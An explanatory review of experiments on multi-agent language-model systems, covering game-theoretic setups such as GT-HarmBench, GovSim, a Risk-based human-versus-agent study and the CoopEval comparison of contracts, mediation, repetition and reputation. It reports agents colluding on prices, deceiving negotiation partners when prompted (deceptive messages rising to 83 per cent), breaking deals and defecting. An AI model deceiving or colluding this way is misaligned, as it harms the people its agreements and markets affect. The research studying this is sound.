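# Empirical research on multi-agent AI systems with current models

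## What is a multi-agent AI system, and how can it fail?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that act separately and either exchange messages or change a shared environment. Two shopping assistants negotiating a price for their owners form such a system, as do twenty copies of a coding program working on the same files. To study these systems, researchers place agents in a game, a market or a simulated workplace, let them act, and record what happens. The agents in recent experiments mostly run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

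### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between calls. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as a "stateless inference engine". For a model to take account of its last move, other software has to include that move in the model's next input. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it observe and act on an environment over many steps. This software, called the scaffold, consists of the prompts, the memory, the tools the model can call (such as a web browser or a payment service) and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report to Australia's industry department, breaks the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the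 outcome, which becomes the input to the next plan. The report's definition of an agent excludes systems without such a loop.

Reid and colleagues call the code that runs the loop a "harness" and reserve "scaffold" for the tools and memory added to it, while *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, treats the two words as equivalent. The broad sense of "scaffold", meaning everything around the model, suits experiments better because changing any part of it changes the agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines how changes in guidance and control can improve performance without changing the model or giving the agent new facts about its task. An agent can have the right information and tools and still not use them reliably. A headline such as "model X cooperates" therefore describes model X with a particular prompt, memory and set of permitted moves.

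An agent's capabilities, or what it can do, are easily confused with its propensities, or what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive a trading partner but rarely do so, or may be able to work out that keeping a bargain is in its interest but break it anyway. One clear success under favourable conditions is enough to establish a capability. A propensity is a frequency, so measuring it takes many trials under conditions similar to those in which people will use the agent.

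Verbs such as "plan", "deceive" and "want" should also be read with caution. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean that an agent produces outputs that would be associated with planning if a human produced them. They make no claim about whether the agent has any underlying understanding or intent, and this limited definition is enough for most experimental work.

### One principal or many

Two agents form a system when they are linked by any channel through which one can affect the other, such as messages in plain English or a file that both read and write. Each running instance of a model has its own context and behaves as a distinct agent, so copies of the same model count separately. The definition in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that agents may hold private information and may pursue their own objectives or those delegated by a principal, the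 person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

Much about a multi-agent system depends on how many principals its agents act for. One company may deploy a team of agents because parts of a job must happen at the same time, or because it wants a spare if one agent fails. It can give every agent the same goal, which people rarely share; even team-mates who both want to win may each want to score the winning point. When agents act for different principals, each pursues its own principal's interests, and any conflict between those interests remains even if every agent obeys perfectly. Reid and colleagues divide these multi-principal systems into those whose owners have agreed on common rules and those whose agents meet on the open internet with no authority over them. In the open case, no single organisation can inspect or correct the whole system.

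Teams are more familiar so far, but even they are less common than the publicity around agents suggests. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that agents were rarely set up to coordinate, except mainly in coding tools that hand sub-tasks to parallel workers. Agents serving different employees also encountered one another by accident, through shared documents and calendars. Customer-facing systems with several components tended to pass a query along in a single hand-off, often with only one agent active at a time. These findings cover a selection of firms at one point in time, and consumers' own agents had already begun to appear as "users" of company services. Still, experiments on large populations of agents with many principals mostly involve a situation that is not yet common.

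Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that language-model agents interact either to perform tasks or to simulate human behaviour. Research on the two looks almost the same, but in a simulation the agent stands in for a person, and the result is good if it matches what people do. Suppose a group of agents empties a lake of fish that real villagers would have managed with care. A social scientist simulating the village would treat this as a fault in the simulation, while someone who expects such agents to manage fisheries would treat it as the main finding.

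### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about exchanging caps. Bill and Rose each own a cap. Each prefers the other's cap to their own, but would most like to have both. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The payoffs below are the conventional ones, with Bill's listed first.

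| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bill defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Rose defects, Bill gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is a dominant strategy for Bill because it gives him more whatever Rose does. The same holds for Rose. So both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

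Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone. Any payoffs in the same order produce the dilemma. With the conventional numbers, 3 also exceeds the average of 5 and 0, so two players who meet repeatedly cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

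Repeating the game can give the players a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another, and that Rose cooperates until Bill first defects, then defects in every later round. If Bill always cooperates, his expected total is 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + ... = 3/(1 − *p*). If he always defects, he gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, though constant defection remains one too. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. What an experimenter tells the players about the length of the game can therefore affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium.

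This analysis assumes players who care only about the payoffs and reason without error. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND Corporation researchers usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the two did not always defect. The players' behaviour differed from the theory's prediction in the first experiment, which is one reason to run experiments on language models as well.

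In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game with two or more players in which each player gains by defecting, but all lose if everyone defects. The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma with two players.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most widely used account of how multi-agent systems can fail is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025). It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

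Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together effectively. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues simulated drivers who must make way for an ambulance. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. The result illustrates how badly two conventions can combine even when each works well among drivers who share it. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting practices, it does not show how often agents would have this problem on real roads.

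Conflict is harm that arises because agents pursue different goals, even if none of them is hostile. For example, a personal assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, nobody could book a table. Hammond and colleagues define conflict more technically, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game for which some other outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Both definitions cover mutual defection, but only the first covers the outcome in which Bill takes 5 and Rose gets nothing. The technical definition oddly excludes that outcome because any change that helps Rose would make Bill worse off.

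Experiments have produced evidence of conflict over shared resources. In GovSim, a set of simulations from 2024, groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

Collusion is a failure in which agents cooperate in a way that harms others or breaks the rules they were set. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. A study that Hammond and colleagues summarise found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across non-monopoly markets overall. This software was far simpler than a language model, and nobody observed an agreement. The case for collusion rests on the pattern of margins, which Hammond and colleagues regard as strong evidence. If "cooperate"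 in the table of payoffs means "keep the price high", two stations that cooperate earn 3 each, while motorists pay more. Whether cooperation counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on whether the people it affects outside the game are considered.

The three failures may also change differently as agents become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals themselves are at odds with the outcome people want and greater ability may make the failures worse.

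Some breakdowns have little to do with goals. An agent may pass on a mistake, or fall for a malicious instruction and spread it. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that cover both these breakdowns and the ways the three failures arise: information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects (small changes in the agents or their connections transform the group's behaviour), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents adapting to one another set off feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust (agents cannot make believable promises, or they bind themselves to harmful ones), emergent agency (the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security (interaction creates new ways to attack the system).

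The factors overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a running catalogue of AI risks, now lists the three failures and seven factors under their own heading, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses the same factors in its review of safety tests. Wide adoption shows that researchers find the scheme convenient, but it isn't evidence of how common the failures are. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the scheme, acknowledged in its February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

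### Where the experiments come from

Researchers were setting programs against one another long before language models existed. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a tournament in which programs, most of them written by game theorists, played the game repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both that tournament and a larger second one, but *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) later showed that its victory depended on the tournament's design. Later experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with no strategy and learns one by trial and error. Most of that work dealt with pure teamwork or pure competition, but from 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues studied social dilemmas in simulated worlds, where agents could respond to each other's conduct over many steps.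 From about 2023 researchers began to use language models as the players. These agents can negotiate in ordinary language and need no training in the particular game, but they also start with habits learned from human writing. Older findings do not automatically apply to them. According to Hammond and colleagues, methods that taught reinforcement-learning agents to reward one another for cooperating had not, by early 2025, transferred to language-model agents in any real way.

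Researchers run these experiments on current models, even though they expect stronger ones to replace them, because the stronger models are not yet available to test and people are already using the current ones. Reid and colleagues date a rapid rise in agents' abilities from late 2024, and the models have not stabilized since, so waiting for that would have delayed this research.

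## How is a strategic game turned into an experiment on language models?

To turn a payoff table into an experiment, researchers choose a game, put its payoffs into words, decide what the agents see and remember, pick the other players, convert each written answer into a move, and score the outcome. Any of these choices can change the result. GT-HarmBench, a set of two-player games written as AI-related crises, is a useful example because its designers tested several alternatives to their choices.

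### Choosing a game and writing it down

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used only games in which two players have two moves each and face the same incentives. They chose six, including the prisoner's dilemma and a control called No Conflict, in which one move is best for everybody. They took their subject matter from the AI risk repository, a running catalogue of AI risks, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judge which games could describe each entry. The 604 entries that involved strategic interaction fitted an average of three games each.

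For each pairing of a risk with a game, GPT-5.1 wrote a first-person story for either player, without game-theoretic terms. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose whether to "limit" or "accelerate" autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. If both limit, they keep rough parity. If only one accelerates, it gains a decisive edge. If both accelerate, they enter an arms race that leaves each worse off than if both had limited. GPT-5.1 also assigned numerical payoffs, which do not appear in the stories, and graded the finished stories for realism and for fit with the intended game.

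When one model classifies, writes and grades, a misunderstanding can easily pass all three stages. Cobben and colleagues therefore added two checks. A program confirmed that the payoffs had the right order in 1,530 of 1,535 scenarios. Two team members also sorted 30 stories into the six games by reading alone, and agreed with each other on 26. The program checked only the numbers, and 30 stories is a small sample, so some scenarios may not convey the intended game.

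Wording can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma 98 per cent of the time when the game was presented as a story, but almost never when the team replaced the stories with bare payoff tables and moves labelled A and B. Across 14 models, this change reduced mutual cooperation by 47 percentage points on average. A story about autonomous weapons contains reasons for restraint that a table of numbers lacks, so the two versions measure different things. Even one sentence added to the prompt could bias play. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Defecting is a great strategy in this game."

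### What the agents see, and whom they meet

Each game in GT-HarmBench lasts one round, and the players exchange no messages. In a repeated game, the scaffold has to supply the history. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* passes the earlier turns to the model as chat messages. A designer could instead supply a summary or only the latest moves, but this would rule out some strategies. Tit-for-tat requires only the other player's last move, while a strategy that never cooperates again after a defection requires a record that goes back to the start.

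The simplest arrangement is self-play, in which a model plays a copy of itself. It takes little compute, and the score depends only on that model's choices. In cross-play, different models play each other. Cobben and colleagues calculated cross-play results without new runs. Their prompts never identified the opponent, so they could pair one model's answer as the first player with another model's answer as the second. The average success rate fell from 63 per cent in self-play to 57 per cent in cross-play. The most cooperative models lost the most. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped by 44 points in the prisoner's dilemma, although it was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models.

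Self-play is the right test for a company that runs copies of one model. When agents will interact with unfamiliar ones, it can overrate a model whose cooperation depends on an equally cooperative partner. The reconstructed cross-play is also limited because a model might have chosen differently if it had been told which model it was playing.

### From an answer to a score

Models answer in prose, so software has to find the move in the text. Cobben and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as failures, though only 0.7 per cent of responses were refusals. The order of the options had a larger effect. In the Coordination game, where players succeed by choosing the same option, success fell by 3 to 21 points, depending on the model, when the team shuffled the options. Many of the earlier matches had come from both copies of the model picking the first option listed.

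The main scoring rule adds up the two players' payoffs and gives credit only when their moves produce the highest total, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. Rewarding equilibrium play would have reversed the ranking, because xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast defected against a copy of itself in 91 per cent of the dilemmas, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 1 per cent.

The first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, tested 15 models on 2,009 scenarios. The models reached the socially best outcome in 62 per cent of cases.

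| Game | Source of difficulty | Socially best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays more whatever the other player does | 44% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different option | 48% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best if both do it and worst if only one does | 58% |
| Chicken | Each gains by being the only aggressor, but mutual aggression is a disaster | 80% |
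| Coordination | The players must match without talking | 87% |
| No Conflict | None | 100% |

The overall figure of 44 per cent depends on the mix of games. If the six games had been weighted equally, it would have been about 70 per cent. It also isn't the rate at which individual players cooperated, because one defector is enough to spoil an outcome.

A later revision uses 1,535 scenarios and re-parsed answers. Its averages are close to the old ones, at 61 per cent overall and 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. But GPT-5 Mini's rate of mutual cooperation in the dilemma rose from 29 to 66 per cent, while no other model's rate changed by more than about ten points. The change may come from the parsing, the scenarios or both, but it shows that a single model's score can be much less reliable than the average. Randomness in the models' answers is a smaller problem. When the team ran 278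 scenarios five times on 13 models, an average of 92 per cent of the repeats matched the scenario's most common outcome.

More capable models did not consistently do better. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from Meta, cooperated with its copy in 77 per cent of the revised prisoner's dilemmas, but it could name the type of game only 11 per cent of the time. It probably cooperated without understanding the temptation to defect, so its high score is weak evidence about how a stronger model would behave.

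Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions, each a short text added to the story. The gains ranged from 13 to 18 points in the first version, but in the revision they range from 3 points for a contract to 31 for a mediator. The wording may explain why the contract and mediator results differ. In the contract text, the other party has committed to the cooperative move, which in a prisoner's dilemma leaves defection as profitable as before. In the mediator text, a respected expert recommends the cooperative move by name, so much of the 31-point gain could come from models following advice. None of the texts changed the payoffs used for scoring. CoopEval, a related benchmark, tests contracts and mediation in games with abstract payoffs.

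### GovSim and the shared lake

Many social dilemmas unfold over months and involve more than two parties. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies these with GovSim, a simulation in which a group shares a resource that grows back unless they take too much. In the fishing version, there are five agents, each running its own instance of the same model. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch and then talk to each other.

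Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills every month. If each takes 12, 40 remain and grow to 80. After the next catch, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but the lake holds only 40, so they empty it.

One remedy for the frequent collapses in 2024 was to add a sentence stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) calls this "universalization", after the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. According to EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a summary page from the group behind GovSim, moral reasoning made the agents significantly better at preserving the resource. But the added sentence also gives the agents a limit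 they would otherwise have to calculate, so the improvement may come as much from that information as from moral reasoning.

The models tested in 2024 are out of date, but researchers still use the design. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to teams of three and five agents and measured survival, total catch, inequality and overuse. These need separate measures because a lake's fish stock can survive even when one agent takes most of the catch.

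Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this variant, each agent needs seven units of fish per round, and an agent that runs out of savings drops out for good. The full lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, but all five survived the twelve rounds in only 21 of 40 runs. When the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, the number rose to 30 of 40, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. These newer models did not reliably manage even an abundant lake, though the starvation rule prevents a direct comparison with the 2024 results.

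Rehm's voting experiment shows how much the presentation of a choice can affect votes. If the lake shrinks too far to feed five, the group may survive only by expelling a member. In a controlled replay, a law to expel someone won approval 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would come in a later crisis. Giving the voters the law's full source code did not close the gap.

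### People against models in Cooperate to Compete

In GovSim, all the agents usually run on one model. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead mixed models from three companies and added human players. It adapted the board game Risk for four players on 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent. No rule enforces deals between players, so a player can promise peace and then attack.

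Forty students and faculty members from the University of California, Berkeley played 82 games in total, with one person facing three agents in each. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with an agent in the human's seat. People won 41.5 per cent of their games, while agents drawn from a pool of six models, some of them deliberately weak, won 22 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the human rate, so whether people outperform AI at this game depends on which models they are compared with.

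People drove harder bargains than the agents did. They closed 83.5 per cent of their negotiations, compared with 94 per cent for the pool of agents, and made 0.06 promises of military support per deal, compared with 0.38. According to the paper's abstract, people were also significantly less reliable partners, but the evidence for this is weaker. People kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements and the pool kept 70.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 per cent, was significantly more reliable than people.

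Some of these differences came from the instructions. In a larger set of games among agents, a prompt to negotiate more aggressively raised an agent's win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 per cent. A prompt to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 per cent, and raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21 to 83 per cent. So the agents could play more ruthlessly and more successfully than they did by default. These gains came against other agents, which tend to accept whatever they are offered, and people might be harder to exploit. The agents' instructions also call a private conversation "collude", while the human interface has a "negotiation" tab. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether that word affects how models bargain.

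### Tournaments

A tournament extends cross-play to many entries and adds up each entry's scores. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) followed the pattern set by Axelrod's contests, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic playing alongside the classic programs. Its seven tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions. The chance that a match would end after each round was 10 or 25 per cent in the basic designs and 75 per cent in a stress test. Under the conventional payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at 10 or 25 per cent but not at 75 per cent, so a player that responds to incentives should defect more in the stress test.

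An entry's score depends on the other entries. In ten-round matches with the conventional payoffs, tit-for-tat loses 9 to 14 against a program that always defects, because tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and both get 1 in each later round. Two cooperating programs earn 30 each. A program that always defects scores 50 against one that always cooperates, which gets 0. The table gives the totals for two tournaments that differ only in the third entrant.

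| Third entrant | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Third entrant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 39 | 64 | 30 |
| A second tit-for-tat | 39 | 28 | 39 |

The defector finishes first against one set of opponents and last against the other, using the same strategy both times. A ranking of language models likewise depends on which opponents they played.

Prizes for rank also reward spite, which is a poor incentive in a contest meant to find cooperative strategies, as Caspar Oesterheld points out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose that the top two entrants have 62 and 60 points before the last match, and that the one in second place can give up 1 point to lower the leader's score by 5. It would then win the tournament by 59 to 57 and take the prize for first place. If the organisers paid by the point, the same move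 would only reduce its winnings. Prizes for rank reward gambling too, since a small chance of winning can be worth more than a reliable place in the middle.

Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove both incentives, but it would pay people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might fall under gambling law. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each entry plays only against entries from the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. In the example, the first two entrants either never meet or never compete for the same prize, so the first has no reason to give up points to make the second lose some.

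With this design, each entry meets about half as many opponents, so its score is a noisier measure of quality. Outsiders could also rerun the published strategies as one big tournament, or compare the two winners' scores, and if that unofficial ranking carried prestige, the spite would return. Organisers could publish only the rankings, but then readers couldn't tell a narrow win from a wide one. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is minor in simple prisoner's dilemmas, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without lowering one's own score much, and more serious in complex games.

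### The Concordia contest

One of the larger tournaments for language-model agents was the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 on an open-source simulation platform of the same name. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest drew 197 participants and that 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model, and the teams supplied only the scaffold. The contest therefore compared scaffolds, and richer teams could not buy a better model.

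The agents faced five kinds of situation, among them merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, and friends choosing a pub. Each entry played in two modes. As a "resident", it filled most of the seats and players written by the organisers filled the rest, which tested whether its cooperation could withstand outsiders. As a "visitor", it joined a group mostly of the organisers' players and had to pick up their conventions. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 that they had not seen.

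The first round created no incentive for spite, because the organisers' players were not competing for a place. In the final round, the leading entries played one another to decide the winner, so the incentive for spite that Oesterheld describes could have returned. The organisers ranked entries with Elo, the chess rating system, because raw scores were not comparable across scenarios. Several other ranking methods produced the same top three.

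The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Scores were ten to twenty points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination. Smith and colleagues labelled the scenarios with these skills before the contest, so they could not fit the labels to the results.

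It is harder to tell whether the low scores were due to the scaffolds, the model or the preparation. Gemma 2 sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and there was no second model to compare it with. Several participants also reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the participants had tuned their scaffolds to those cases. Without the unseen scenarios, higher scores from that tuning would have been mistaken for skill at cooperation.

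## Which theories of cooperation can be tested on current models?

The Concordia teams tried to produce cooperation by improving the agents. Game theory offers another approach, which is to keep the agents' goals the same and change the rules they interact under. A cooperation mechanism is a rule, such as a contract or a reputation record, that can make cooperation worthwhile for each agent. Language models are convenient for comparing mechanisms because the same model can play under any rules that a prompt can describe, whereas researchers usually had to build earlier game-playing programs for one mechanism at a time.

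Letting players talk before a prisoner's dilemma, or having an outsider recommend moves, doesn't change their incentives. Either player can break a promise without penalty, and defecting still gives each a better result whatever the other does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that can change the outcome even among selfish players: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

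### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Repetition can sustain cooperation because a player who defects risks losing future cooperation. The earlier calculation for Bill and Rose showed that, under the conventional payoffs, this threat can be enough when the probability of another round is at least 0.5. In the theory of repeated games, that probability acts as the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one.

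Under a reputation mechanism, each player meets a new partner every round, and the partner can look up what the player did before. The same threshold applies, but later partners carry out the punishment. If the record shows only moves, punishing a cheat can damage a player's own reputation. Suppose Rose defects against a known cheat. Her next partner sees only that she defected and may take her for a cheat too. Under a rule called "standing", a player loses its good reputation only by defecting against someone with a good reputation. To apply this rule, players need to know whom Rose was facing, whom that player had faced, and so on.

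A mediator is a third party that players can let decide for them. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If Rose delegates, Bill gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting on his own and 0 by cooperating on his own. If Rose acts for herself, delegating gives Bill the same payoff as defecting. So delegating is never worse for Bill than acting alone, and it is better whenever Rose delegates.

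Contracts change the payoffs. Suppose Bill and Rose agree that whoever defects gives 3 points to the other. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Bill defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Bill now gets 3 points by cooperating, whatever Rose does, and only 2 or 1 by defecting, so cooperating is his dominant strategy. Any payment above 2 points has this effect. Both players have a reason to sign, because each expects 3 points with the contract and 1 without it. Unlike the contract text in GT-HarmBench, this contract removes the temptation to defect. But it requires someone to enforce the payment, and the players must have something of value to transfer.

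### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem about these mechanisms. It applies to any game in which the players each move once, at the same time, and some outcome would give every player strictly more than an equilibrium does. The players can obtain the payoffs of that better outcome in an equilibrium of the game with mediation or contracts. They can also do so under repetition or a full reputation record, if the chance of further rounds is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the original equilibrium is mutual defection and the better outcome is mutual cooperation.

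The new equilibrium is "subgame perfect", which means no player would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, even at points the game never reaches if everyone follows their plan. The equilibrium therefore can't depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

The proof uses the same idea for each mechanism. Everyone follows a plan that leads to the better outcome, and any departure sends everyone back to the original equilibrium. This threat is credible because no player gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and it deters because everyone prefers the better outcome. A past defection triggers the return under repetition, while the group's failure to adopt the right mediator or contract triggers it under mediation and contracts.

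The theorem establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but defecting in every round and refusing every contract is also an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. The experiments also depart slightly from the theorem's conditions, because the models are shown only the last three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker version, in which the threats need not be credible, for short histories and for reputation records that leave out the partners' own partners.

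### The CoopEval experiment

CoopEval keeps the models and games fixed and changes only the mechanism. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on and off. They played four social dilemmas:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which also has a repetition threshold of 0.5;
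- a public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it into a pot that grows by half and is shared equally;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price;
- a trust game, in which an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner who can share the returns or keep them.

The team prompted each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels. For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a design, the group voted, and the winning design applied. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

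The table rescales the payoffs so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not calculated |
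| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best on average, but repetition beat them in the trust game. Repetition's average is low mainly because of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, where a player cannot punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player. The averages for repetition and mediation have margins of error of 0.14 and 0.08, so it is uncertain which of the two did better.

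Contracts raised the total payoff, but the players did not always share it evenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, because other players' payments added to its score. Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, though the margin of error on that result is very wide.

The reputation results are the furthest from the theory. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as the theory recommends. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so players gained little from a good record. Adding the records of earlier partners, which the standing rule needs, did not improve the results and may have made them worse.

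### What happens when better-paid models spread

The averages assume that each model makes up an equal share of the population, but people would probably switch to models that earn more. Replicator dynamics, a tool from evolutionary game theory, describes this selection. Let *x* be the share of one type of player, *f* its average payoff against the current population, and *m* the average payoff of the whole population. The share changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *m*), so it grows when the type earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

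Suppose half of a population always cooperates in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs, and the other half always defects. The cooperators average 1.5 points and the defectors 3, so the defectors spread until almost everyone earns 1. Under the 3-point contract, the cooperators average 3 and the defectors 1.5, so the cooperators spread instead.

Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of this process on the payoffs from their experiment. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only frequent cooperator, died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 0.99. They left out the reputation mechanisms because partners change every round, so one model has no fixed payoff against another.

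The scores rose because models that handled a mechanism badly lost their share of the population, not because any model learned during the calculation. A score close to 1 therefore means that, in each game, some model or mix of models from the original six cooperates almost perfectly with itself. This is encouraging because selection on selfish payoffs favored cooperation. But no new agent could enter the population, and Tewolde and colleagues have yet to test agents built specifically to exploit the others.

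### Implementations and families

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, cautions that the ranking compares particular implementations and does not settle which family of mechanisms is best, because the experiment included only one or two versions of each. The vote on mediators, for instance, spared players a coordination problem, since they could have delegated to different mediators if they had faced several similar ones at once. The reputation mechanisms gave players raw histories but no agreed norm for interpreting them. A system that applied the standing rule itself and labelled each player "good" or "bad" might do much better.

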